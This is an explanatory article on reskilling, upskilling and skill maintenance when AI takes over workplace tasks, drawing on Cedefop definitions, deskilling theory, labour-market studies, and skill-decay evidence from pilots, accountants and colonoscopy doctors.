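# Reskilling, upskilling and protection against deskilling when AI changes work

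## Skills, tasks and the three goals

Reskilling, upskilling and skill maintenance are three aims of training and practice at work. Reskilling prepares a person for different work, upskilling makes them better at the work they already do, and skill maintenance preserves their ability to do work that a machine now mostly does. Employers and governments have talked about reskilling and upskilling for decades, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) into offices has made both more urgent. Skill maintenance gets less attention. It matters when a worker no longer does a task every day but must still be able to do it, either to catch the machine's mistakes or to take over when it fails.

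### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice or phoning a customer, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Cedefop's *Terminology of European education and training policy* (2024), a glossary from the EU's agency for vocational training, similarly defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or is meant to perform, for an employer or in self-employment. It makes sense to start from tasks because employers rarely introduce AI one job at a time. A hospital buys a tool that writes up consultations, or a bank buys one that summarises contracts, and the tool takes over one task in several people's jobs and leaves the rest.

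Researchers define an occupation's AI exposure as the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?* (2026), a brief by the consultant Joseph Antoun for the EU-funded Digital Skills & Jobs Platform, cites a 2025 index from the International Labour Organization and the Polish research institute NASK. According to the index, one in four jobs worldwide is exposed, and most of these are expected to change rather than disappear because they still need human input. Exposure measures what is technically possible, so an occupation can score high even if most of its employers have not bought any AI tools.

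AI can do a task itself, as when a system reads and files incoming forms without human review. It can also assist by answering a question or proposing a draft, while a person stays responsible for the result. The distinction is unclear in practice. If someone approves ninety-five of every hundred drafts unchanged, the system is nominally an assistant but makes most of the decisions. Cedefop defines automation as production "with minimal human intervention" but does not specify how much checking counts as minimal. Its comment that jobs built on information processing are less likely to be automated is also outdated, because it rests largely on research that predates current language models, which are now routinely used for drafting, summarising and classifying.

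### How much AI people use at work

According to surveys from 2026, a large minority of American workplaces use AI, but only for a small part of the working day. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly, according to a two-year study by Jobs for the Future, The Families & Workers Fund and Gallup. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charted the Census Bureau's figures of 22 October, in which 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff reported using AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49.

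Generative AI use looks more modest when measured in hours. In the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey series described in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, but it accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If users and non-users work similar weeks, that comes to about one hour in seven for the users. The effect on skills depends a good deal on what work they do in those hours. Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, though most noticed no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

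Few employers have cut staff because of AI so far. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) examines a Census supplement, run from November 2025 to February 2026, that asked firms how AI had affected their headcount over six months. No change was the answer from 95.7% of firms, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, however, so if all the reported changes came from those firms, roughly one AI-using firm in nine had cut staff because of it, and slightly more had added staff. Executives expect somewhat more change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but on average the executives predicted a 0.7% cut in employment over the next three.

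Headcounts cannot pick up a change inside a job, though, and most of what follows concerns people who are still employed.

### Skill and practice

A skill is a person's learned ability to do a task well, and the way to test for it is to see what the person can do. When someone works with an AI tool, the quality of the finished work depends on both the person and the tool. Unaided performance, meaning how well someone does the task with the tool switched off, isolates the person's contribution.

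People build most working skills, and largely maintain them, by doing a task repeatedly and seeing the results. This usually happens without planning. An accountant who closes the books every month stays able to do so, at no extra cost to the employer, because the practice is part of the job. When an employer buys an AI tool to save time on a task, it can unintentionally remove the opportunities people had to learn and practice that task.

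Skills can also be general, meaning useful to many employers, or firm-specific, meaning useful only to the present one. The economist Gary Becker drew this distinction in the 1960s, and it still shapes arguments about who should pay for training, since a worker can take a general skill to a competitor. Cedefop's "job-specific" skills, the specialised abilities that a particular job requires, are not necessarily firm-specific. Estimating the cost of water damage is a job-specific skill but also a general one, because every property insurer wants it. Knowing which of one insurer's forms triggers a second review is firm-specific.

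### An invented claims office

In this invented example, an insurance company's office settles household claims, such as those for burst pipes, stolen bicycles and storm damage. Its staff include a veteran adjuster, who assesses losses and decides what the company owes, a claims handler, an intake clerk and a trainee. The company brings in an AI system that reads each claim, sorts it and drafts a decision on the routine ones, but a person still has to sign.

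A year later, the veteran adjuster signs decisions all day and rarely makes one from scratch. The handler who used to settle bicycle claims now works on complex ones, such as a fire with disputed liability and three insurers. The intake clerk's job of reading and routing forms is gone. The easy cases that the trainee would once have spent a year on now go to the system first.

**The clerk needs reskilling.** Cedefop defines it as training in new skills "giving access either to a new occupation or to new professional activities". The clerk might train as a payroll administrator for another employer or as a handler for the same one. Both count as reskilling because the definition requires a change of work, not of employer. The clerk can still sort forms as well as before, but the skill has lost market value, which is called skill obsolescence.

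**The handler needs upskilling.** Cedefop defines upskilling as short-term, targeted training, typically after initial education, aimed at "supplementing, improving or updating knowledge, skills and competences". The core of this definition is right, but "short-term" and "training" are too narrow. The handler will probably learn more about fire claims from working for a few months beside a colleague who has settled dozens of them than from a course. Upskilling is defined by its purpose, which is to get better at, or up to date with, work one already does. EU policy also uses the word more loosely. Under the 2016 Upskilling Pathways recommendation, member states are to offer adults with low skills a route to basic literacy, numeracy and digital competence, whatever their job and even if they have none.

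**The veteran adjuster needs skill maintenance.** The ability to decide a claim is still valuable, because the adjuster's signature is supposed to mean that someone competent has looked at it. The adjuster risks skill loss, a decline in what they can do unaided. People often call this deskilling, but that word has other senses too, including a change in the job itself. To maintain the skill, the adjuster might decide a batch of claims each week before seeing the system's drafts, then compare the two.

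Policy has no equally settled term for this goal, at least in Cedefop's vocabulary. The English index has no entry for skill maintenance, refresher training or deskilling. The closest match is the entry for "skills obsolescence", which lists "atrophy of skills due to insufficient use" alongside ageing and illness, technological change in the job, shifts of employment between sectors, and company restructuring. Cedefop therefore recognises the problem, but the entry's related terms include reskilling and upskilling and nothing for keeping a skill in use. Cedefop's definition of continuing education, as given in lifelong-learning.lu's *Continuing education and training*, has the same gap. It lists the aims as upskilling, reskilling and personal or professional development, so maintaining a skill would have to count as personal or professional development.

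One glossary is weak evidence about every profession. Requiring regular practice to maintain a skill is an old idea. Pilots, for example, must have made a set number of recent take-offs and landings before they may carry passengers. Still, a training survey built on Cedefop's categories would have no obvious place to record an afternoon that staff spent practising their skills by deciding claims with the AI system off.

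None of the three goals fits the trainee exactly. Skill maintenance does not apply because the trainee has no skill yet to maintain, and reskilling does not apply because the trainee is not changing jobs. Upskilling is the closest, since the trainee is learning the job they hold, but "improving or updating" assumes a starting point that the trainee lacks. The trainee's risk is never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people formerly learned it. Like the veteran, the trainee needs real cases to decide without the draft. The trainee needs many more of them, though, and somebody to explain the mistakes.

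These needs depend on a person's situation, so one person can have several of them within a few years. Suppose the handler spends the first year learning complex claims, which is upskilling. In the second year the company upgrades the system to draft complex decisions too, and the handler starts to exercise that new judgement as little as the veteran does, so the handler now needs practice to maintain it. In the third year the company moves all its fire claims to another city, and the handler, who does not want to move, retrains as a building-safety inspector, which is reskilling.

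### Hard cases

The line between reskilling and upskilling is sometimes unclear, and translation is probably the best example. Suppose an agency starts to run every text through machine translation and pays its translators to correct the output. Learning to do this looks like upskilling, because the translators keep the same occupation and clients and still produce a readable text in another language. But correcting a machine's sentences all day is arguably a "new professional activity", which would make it reskilling under Cedefop's wording. The Luxembourg page describes reskilling as learning new skills "for a career move", which points back to upskilling.

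A useful way to tell upskilling from reskilling is by how much of the old skill the new work still uses. A translator who moves to editing machine translation has to notice when a fluent sentence says something the original does not. That takes most of what a translator knows, so upskilling is the better label. The translator also needs maintenance, because editing depends on an ability to translate that the translator now seldom uses. If the agency instead trained the translator to manage projects or sell its services, little of the old skill would carry over, and reskilling would be the natural word even with the same employer.

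Updating skills is also easy to confuse with maintaining them. If the insurer rewrites its policies and the veteran adjuster takes a course on the new wording, that is upskilling, because the standard for doing the job well has changed. Maintenance is meant to keep the adjuster from falling below a standard that has stayed the same. The adjuster can do both at once by practising on claims under the new wording with the system off.

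Learning to use the AI tool is also upskilling, and employers offer a lot of it. It can improve the adjuster's results with the tool but not their unaided work. An office that reports better decisions after such a course has shown that its people work better with the system. To find out whether the veteran could still settle a burst-pipe claim alone, the office would have to switch the system off for a while.

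## Deskilled jobs and deskilled workers

A veteran insurance adjuster may still settle a burst-pipe claim as well as ever with the AI system switched off. People might still call the adjuster deskilled, because the job now consists mostly of signing off on the system's output. They also use the word when employers stop paying for a skill, or when a company finds that nobody on its staff can do something it used to do. These changes often happen together, but they need different remedies. Practice helps someone whose skills are rusty, but it doesn't help someone whose skill is no longer in demand.

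### Four changes under one name

Job deskilling happens when a job changes to require less skill, regardless of what the worker can do. For example, a restaurant's new owner might order all the sauces ready-made, leaving the chef only to heat and plate the food. The chef can still make every sauce, other restaurants would pay as much for that ability as before, and the restaurant could go back to the old menu immediately.

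A surgeon who returns to work with slower hands after a year's illness has lost skill, but the job has not been deskilled. Operating demands as much skill as before, hospitals pay the same for it, and the surgeon's colleagues can still do it.

Satellite navigation can cause skill obsolescence for a London taxi driver who spent years memorising the city, even if the driver still knows every street and works from memory as before. A newcomer with a phone can find the same address, so passengers have less reason to pay extra for the driver's knowledge. If the driver starts using navigation, the job also demands less skill, and after some years the driver's memory of the streets may fade.

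An organisation can also lose skills. Suppose only two people in a workshop that builds church organs know how to adjust the pipes so that they sound right, and both leave for a rival. The workshop can no longer finish an organ, even though those two are as skilled as ever and everyone else's job is the same.

An organisation often loses a skill because its people do. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) recounts a case that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in 2023. A company relied on a highly automated accounting package until its accountants could no longer carry out one process without it. It then switched to a less automated package, and disruption followed. Regular practice might have protected this company, whereas the organ workshop needed a third person who knew the craft.

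### Braverman on planning and execution

The best-known argument that industry deskills work is about jobs. Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith who became a publisher, made it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). An employer buys workers' time, but hiring them doesn't settle how much work they will do in it. If only the workers know how to do the job, they can largely decide how long it takes. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", therefore advised managers to collect that knowledge, plan each step in an office and hand out instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It gives managers control over the pace and leaves workers with jobs that need little thought.

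Dividing skilled work also makes labour cheaper, an argument Braverman took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a repair takes ten hours, of which two need a machinist at $40 an hour and eight need only someone careful at $15. Having the machinist do the whole repair costs $400, while splitting it costs $80 plus $120, or $200. The employer saves by no longer paying for skill during the hours that don't use it, and so has a reason to divide the work even if nobody works faster.

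Braverman did not think that machines forced this outcome. His main example was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. He argued that machinists could have learned to write the code, but firms tended to give the programming to office staff and leave machinists to load and watch the machine. The insurer can similarly choose whether to have adjusters decide before they see the system's draft or only sign it.

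Critics have challenged the argument's assumptions about what managers want. Andrew Friedman, a British economist, pointed out in 1977 that managers who depend on their workers' goodwill often give them considerable discretion, because close control breeds resistance and wastes what workers know. Others objected that Braverman generalised from declining crafts. A craft can lose its skill content while the economy as a whole adds skilled jobs elsewhere, though this does little to help machinists whose own work has been deskilled.

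Another reply is that computers can take over the dull parts of a job. Evidence for this predates Braverman's book. According to Crowston and Bolici, Mann and Williams found in 1960 that when an organisation moved to electronic data processing, the new system eliminated many routine jobs and enlarged some others.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes paper mills where operators had judged the pulp by touch and smell, each tending one stage of production. Computer control moved them to screens, where they could follow and adjust much more of the process. Their jobs then required more skill, and they took over some of the managers' work. Zuboff did not think this would happen everywhere, because software contains its designers' assumptions about the work and formal rules can crowd out workers' own judgement.

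The mill also shows why the meanings need separating. The operators' jobs grew, but an operator who no longer handles pulp has little chance to keep up the old feel for it. The same computer system could therefore enlarge a job and weaken one of the worker's skills.

### Skills that decay and skills that lose their market

Economists tend to call the deskilling of workers skills obsolescence. In *The Economics of Skills Obsolescence*, De Grip and van Loo (2002) reviewed the literature and distinguished technical obsolescence, in which a skill deteriorates through wear or lack of use, from economic obsolescence, in which the worker keeps the skill but it is worth less. They also list organisational forgetting. Most earlier research had looked at atrophy and at workers who had lost their jobs.

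Cedefop, whose list of causes draws partly on this work, defines obsolescence as skills being "out of date or no longer in demand", which covers both kinds and applies to organisations as well as individuals. The definition is too broad to guide a response. A programmer who comes back after five years away, for example, may only find work at lower pay. The programmer may have forgotten a lot, or employers may have moved to another language, and the pay cut alone doesn't show which. Setting the programmer a task in the old language would show which it is. Someone who does badly needs practice, while someone who does well needs to learn another language or find another employer.

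De Grip and van Loo point out that the right measure of skill obsolescence depends on its cause. Wages and job advertisements can show that a skill has lost its market, but only a test of what people can do unaided reliably shows that the skill has decayed. Each kind of obsolescence can also cause the other. Workers stop practising a skill that no longer pays, so it decays, and workers whose skills have decayed are worth less to employers once employers notice.

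### Which tasks the machine takes

Braverman and Zuboff disagree about what automation does to jobs partly because the machines they studied took over different tasks. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson theorize that every job combines easier and harder tasks, and that the effect of automation depends on which ones it removes.

In a made-up example, a claims handler has four tasks with different expertise scores: typing up the claimant's details (1), booking an inspection (2), estimating the damage (7) and deciding a disputed liability (10). The average score is 5. If software automates the typing and booking, the average for the remaining tasks rises to 8.5. If it automates the estimates and liability decisions instead, the average falls to 1.5. Software automates two of the four tasks in both cases, so a count of automated tasks would not show the difference.

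Pay and employment are expected to move in opposite directions. When a job loses its hard tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and wages fall. When it loses its easy tasks, workers who can do the hard ones spend all their time on them and produce more, so their wages rise. But few other people qualify, so employment falls relative to other occupations.

Autor and Thompson describe two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, who kept the harder problems, such as reconciling accounts that did not match. They also took over tracking and pricing calculations from inventory clerks, whose remaining work was counting stock and filling shelves.

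| US occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Suppose, in the formal model, that machines take over the tasks that need the least expertise first and then progressively harder ones. A worker must be able to do every task in the job that the machine cannot, so only people who can do the hardest of these tasks can enter the occupation. As long as machines cannot do that task, each advance in automation raises the occupation's wage. Once they can, anyone can do the job, and the wage drops at once to that of unskilled work. Several years of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that an occupation is safe.

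Automation does not always start with the least skilled tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes Amazon's warehouses, where software first took over much of the thinking and left people with the physical work. Robots are now set to take over a large part of the physical work too, and the remaining jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

### How well the expertise theory holds up

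To test the theory, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise involved in thousands of tasks. They scored the words in task descriptions from two American government catalogues of occupations, published in 1977 and 2018. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary reading and appears mostly in one field. "Elasticity" counts because it nearly always comes from economics, but "pernicious" does not because, though rare, it appears in all sorts of writing. They then used a language model's numerical representations of the sentences to match tasks across the two catalogues and identify which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost, kept or gained.

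Changes in wages and employment were consistent with the theory. With the number of tasks held constant, an increase in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation was associated with roughly 1.8% higher wages and 5% lower employment over a decade. Occupations that gained tasks, whether easy or hard, tended to gain both pay and workers.

Those are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the wages. So the researchers also made predictions from the 1977 catalogue alone. They had a language model label each task as routine or not, then calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks disappeared. Expertise would rise in 173 occupations and fall in 127. Wages followed the prediction in both groups. The employment result is less robust. The predicted changes had essentially no relationship with employment until the researchers dropped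 four occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators.

The word scores have obvious flaws. "Mop" scores as fairly expert because it is rare in print, and Autor and Thompson had to correct for such cases. Managers score too low because the catalogues describe their work in vague, common words. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive", which seems right.

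The figures also describe occupations, not the people in them. Inventory clerks' average pay could have fallen because experienced clerks earned less or because less experienced people joined, and the estimates are too imprecise to show how much each contributed. Likewise, accounting clerks' work came to require more expertise while half a million of their positions disappeared. Some clerks presumably learned to do the harder work, and others left. A more demanding job creates an opportunity for upskilling, but the wage figures don't show how many clerks gained new skills.

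The theory applies fairly directly to training policy, because an occupation's AI exposure does not show whether the exposed tasks are the hard ones. Autor and Thompson warn in their essay that a government that retrains everyone in exposed occupations could move people out of jobs whose pay was about to rise.

### Levelling is a different thing

Several studies have found that AI tools narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers by helping the weaker ones more. Crowston and Bolici interpret this levelling as deskilling, arguing that a worker no longer needs to be as skilled to perform well. They classify six of the eleven entries in their table of studies as deskilling, four as "skill maintaining" and one as a mixture of automation and upskilling.

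Levelling, where an AI tool narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, doesn't show whether either group has gained or lost skill. Suppose a strong writer drafts ten letters a day and a weak one six. With an AI tool, the strong writer drafts eleven and the weak one ten, so the gap shrinks from four letters to one. If they lose the tool after a year and go back to ten and six, neither has lost any skill. If the weak writer now manages eight, they have learned from using the tool. If the strong writer drops to eight, they have lost skill. Crowston and Bolici themselves say it is an open question whether people who use such a system learn to do the task on their own.

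One of their own cases shows that the deskilling label can mislead. In a 2021 experiment by Luo and colleagues, an AI system analyzed the calls of 429 sales agents and coached them on how to deal with customers. Middle-ranked agents improved most, and the weakest improved too once the system gave them fewer suggestions at a time. The table lists this as deskilling, but agents who sell more after coaching have quite possibly become more skilled at selling.

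The interpretation makes better sense as a claim about jobs. If people without the old skill can now do the work, the job requires less skill. Levelling among existing staff is weak evidence of that, because the employer chose them all for having some of the skill already. An experiment by Campero and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They had professional programmers recreate a web page, some of them with an AI model that wrote code, and then gave the model and the task to 50 people who were not programmers. Of those, 95% finished, in about the same time as the professionals, so the entry requirement had fallen for that task at least.

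A task is only part of a job, however. In a study of credit-card sales by Jia and colleagues, an AI telephone system made the first calls to find out who was interested, and human agents did the selling. The best agents were then 2.8 times as likely as the weakest to make a sale. Crowston and Bolici count this as upskilling because skill matters more in the remaining work. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the AI system had taken over the easy task.

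Their more useful prediction is that levelling will happen where the tool gets its instructions automatically and its output is easy to judge and needs little editing, because the work then leaves no room for expertise. This fits the customer-support study they cite, in which novices gained a great deal and the best agents almost nothing. Where the output is harder to judge, experts can gain more. Among medical coders, who assign billing codes to patients' records, an AI tool helped experienced staff most because they could spot its wrong suggestions faster. The table lists this result as "skill maintaining", meaning that experienced staff kept their advantage. It does not show that the coders maintained their skills, since nobody checked whether they could still work as well without the tool.

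### What freelance clients pay for

Levelling may still hurt stronger workers if clients come to believe that AI has made everyone's output similar, because clients then have less reason to pay for experience. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the UCLA Anderson School of Management looked for this effect on Upwork, a large website where clients hire freelancers for short contracts. They followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

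For each quarter, they built a statistical model that predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win, based on the person's self-description, education and work history, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They estimated the contribution of each kind of information by adding it to models with every possible combination of the others and averaging how much the prediction changed. Then they compared how these contributions changed in fields with high and low AI exposure, of which translation was the most exposed.

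After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed fields won about 7% fewer contracts than those in unexposed fields. The combined contribution of the three kinds of information about skill fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Over the last four quarters, the fall was 10.1% and the rise 1.8%, so both changes were still growing after three years. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditisation, in which clients treat freelancers as more interchangeable and choose more by price.

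The 7.8% is less impressive than it looks. By construction, the four contributions add up to the predicted number of contracts, measured against the average, so when contracts fell by 7%, the contributions had to fall by about as much in total. The paper acknowledges this and stresses that price rose regardless. A translator's profile also shows that the person is a translator, as well as how good they are. If clients bought less translation, the profile would predict fewer contracts, even if clients valued a good translator over a poor one exactly as much as before.

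Comparisons between stronger and weaker freelancers deal with this better. Siddiq and Zhang split the sample by how much the freelancers' skill information had helped them before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by 6.2% more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones, and by 10.3% more in the final four quarters. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. That shift was not statistically significant over the whole period, but it was in the final four quarters, when it reached 7.9%. The "stronger" freelancers were largely those who had already been winning the most contracts, so the test comes close to measuring whether the busiest people lost ground. An earlier study, summarised by its researchers in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, also found 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings for freelancers in exposed occupations, with the worst effects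 among experienced freelancers.

The Upwork study did not test freelancers' skills, so a translator who lost half their clients may still translate as well as in 2022, and would then be in the taxi driver's position. The sample also excludes anyone without a contract in 2022, so it cannot show whether newcomers took some of the work, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts they would if AI had removed the expert part of it. Freelance contracts are short and end in a clear product, which makes them unusually easy to compare on price. An employee whose manager has watched them work for ten years may be less exposed to such comparisons.

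When a skill loses market value, workers may eventually lose the skill too. Siddiq and Zhang suggest that freelancers in fields exposed to AI now have less reason to earn certificates, build portfolios and cultivate a reputation. If some of them respond by studying less and taking on less demanding work, they will get less practice, and their skills could start to decay.

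## How experienced workers lose skills they stop practising

Lack of practice, which may erode freelancers' skills, is only one reason experienced people do worse without a tool. They may also try less hard because they expect help, or get used to accepting the tool's answers. These causes can look alike, but someone who has forgotten how to do a task needs practice, while someone who has stopped concentrating may recover quickly.

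### Forgetting, effort and acceptance

People forget how to do a task when they stop doing it. After two years of signing off on the system's decisions, the veteran adjuster at the invented insurance company may no longer remember what to ask a builder about fire damage. Concentrating harder would not bring the questions back, so the adjuster would have to look them up or work through some cases again.

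A worker who starts making less effort still has the skill. If an AI system usually flags suspicious photographs, an insurance adjuster may start to skim them, and may keep skimming when the system is down. The adjuster's unaided performance then falls, even though they could still spot a faked photograph by looking properly. A few days of working alone, or a reminder that nobody else is checking, might be enough to break the habit.

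Acceptance affects the adjuster's work while the tool is on. Every correct draft gives the adjuster a reason to trust the next one, and checking takes time, so the adjuster checks less often. That is sensible up to a point, but it goes wrong when people follow a mistaken suggestion despite evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. Acceptance can also lead to forgetting, because checking drafts may be the only practice the adjuster still gets.

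An employer could separate forgetting from reduced effort by testing people twice without the AI tool, the second time with a bonus for accuracy. A bonus can make people concentrate, but it can't restore forgotten skills. The main studies of experienced workers did not run this test, so it is often unclear how much skill the workers lost.

### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 measurements from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. These people had lost almost no skill immediately after training, but 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about nine in ten people who have just finished training.

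Without practice, people retained physical skills better than mental ones, and skill at tasks that reward speed better than skill at tasks that reward accuracy. This is a concern for offices, where most of the work that AI takes over is mental and has to be accurate.

The figures probably overstate the risk to veterans. Someone with twenty years of experience has kept practising long after first getting the task right, which slows forgetting, and a worker with an AI tool usually still sees the task even if the tool does most of it. The research also has gaps. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills with a physical component, criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most with short breaks from practice. According to *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), there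 is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain after disuse.

Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. In the 1880s, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and timed himself relearning them. After a month, relearning a list still took him about a fifth less time than first learning it. People should retain more of a skill that makes sense to them than of a list of syllables, but nobody has an equally precise figure for professional skills lost to automation.

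### Which flying skills pilots kept

Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to computers. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without any flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults.

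In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect. They had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, fly in a simulator with various systems switched on or off.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On the way to the airport, without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 attempts and missed the assigned speed 7 times in 48. They missed the speed 4 times with the autopilot on, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way even sometimes.

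The pilots had more trouble with navigation. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step, but the researchers had the pilots do this themselves using radio beacons. None of the pilots had been practising this kind of navigation. All but one could still tune the equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers recorded.

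The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced faults. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or avoid the consequences. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 set off the stall warning, and half did so at least four times. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling faults in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures and so do little to prepare pilots for new ones.

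About every two minutes, the experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. An equally plausible explanation is that inattentive pilots make more errors whether or not they have forgotten anything, and a correlation among 16 people isn't enough to tell which is right. The researchers had not tested these pilots before, so they inferred the decline from the fact that all 16 had once trained extensively in this kind of navigation.

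### Accountants who trusted their software

Pilots can find out in a simulator which skills they have lost, but the accountants in a case that Crowston and Bolici recount found out when their employer replaced its software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the case from 25 interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked at the firm.

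The accountants tracked how clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value as they wore out. A Finnish company can write off different amounts in its accounts and its tax return, so somebody has to follow the differences for years. From 2008 a specialised program did nearly all of this. It did the calculations, filled in the tax forms and suggested answers to questions the tax office might ask, though it was not an AI system.

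The program was reliable, and the accountants gradually stopped paying attention. They no longer followed how it calculated its figures, although it had a function that explained the calculations and they were still legally responsible for the reports. One accountant with 15 years at the firm recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Another often stopped listening during training on new tax rules because the program would apply the rules anyway, and a third pasted its suggested replies into correspondence with the tax office.

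In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked most of these functions. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same case, reports that the accountants could not list the features they needed because they did not know everything the old program had done. They later noticed that the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation for two years.

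To recover their skills, the accountants studied the regulations and copied the old program's reports into spreadsheets to work out its logic. They wrote manuals together, took courses at the chamber of commerce and bought advice from the company that made the program. In November 2016, at least ten months after the switch, three experienced accountants said they were still struggling. Relearning at work can therefore take much longer than laboratory studies might suggest, although these accountants also had a heavier workload.

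One of the three people who had used both systems had never done the work by hand, so hers was a case of never-skilling. The researchers also relied on people's memories of what they used to be able to do. But the missing allocations show that the firm had lost a necessary ability, whatever the exact mix of forgetting and never learning. The accounting manager still thought the program highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*

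### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. The doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In November and December 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the tool was on some days and off on others.

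The researchers compared examinations done without AI during roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The rate fell at all four centres. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the tool arrived.

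If the fall is real, forgetting probably doesn't explain it, because the doctors performed 648 examinations without AI in those three months, almost as many as before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the tool made the doctors less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. A drop in attention could perhaps reverse within weeks, but Budzyń and colleagues did not follow the doctors for long enough to find out.

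The fall may not be real, because the patients and the workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may rush, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

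The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the later patients were men and more had sedation, both of which would normally raise that chance. They adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under and over 60, and they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. Surprisingly, this was lower than their rate without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI only partly made up for the decline in the doctors' own performance. If so, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI, because the doctors working without it had already got worse. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

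*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a critical review of such evidence, adds that the study's secondary results did not decline significantly. However, the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, like the main result. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance, so the objection is weaker here than it sounds. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, which is more reassuring because these are the most dangerous.

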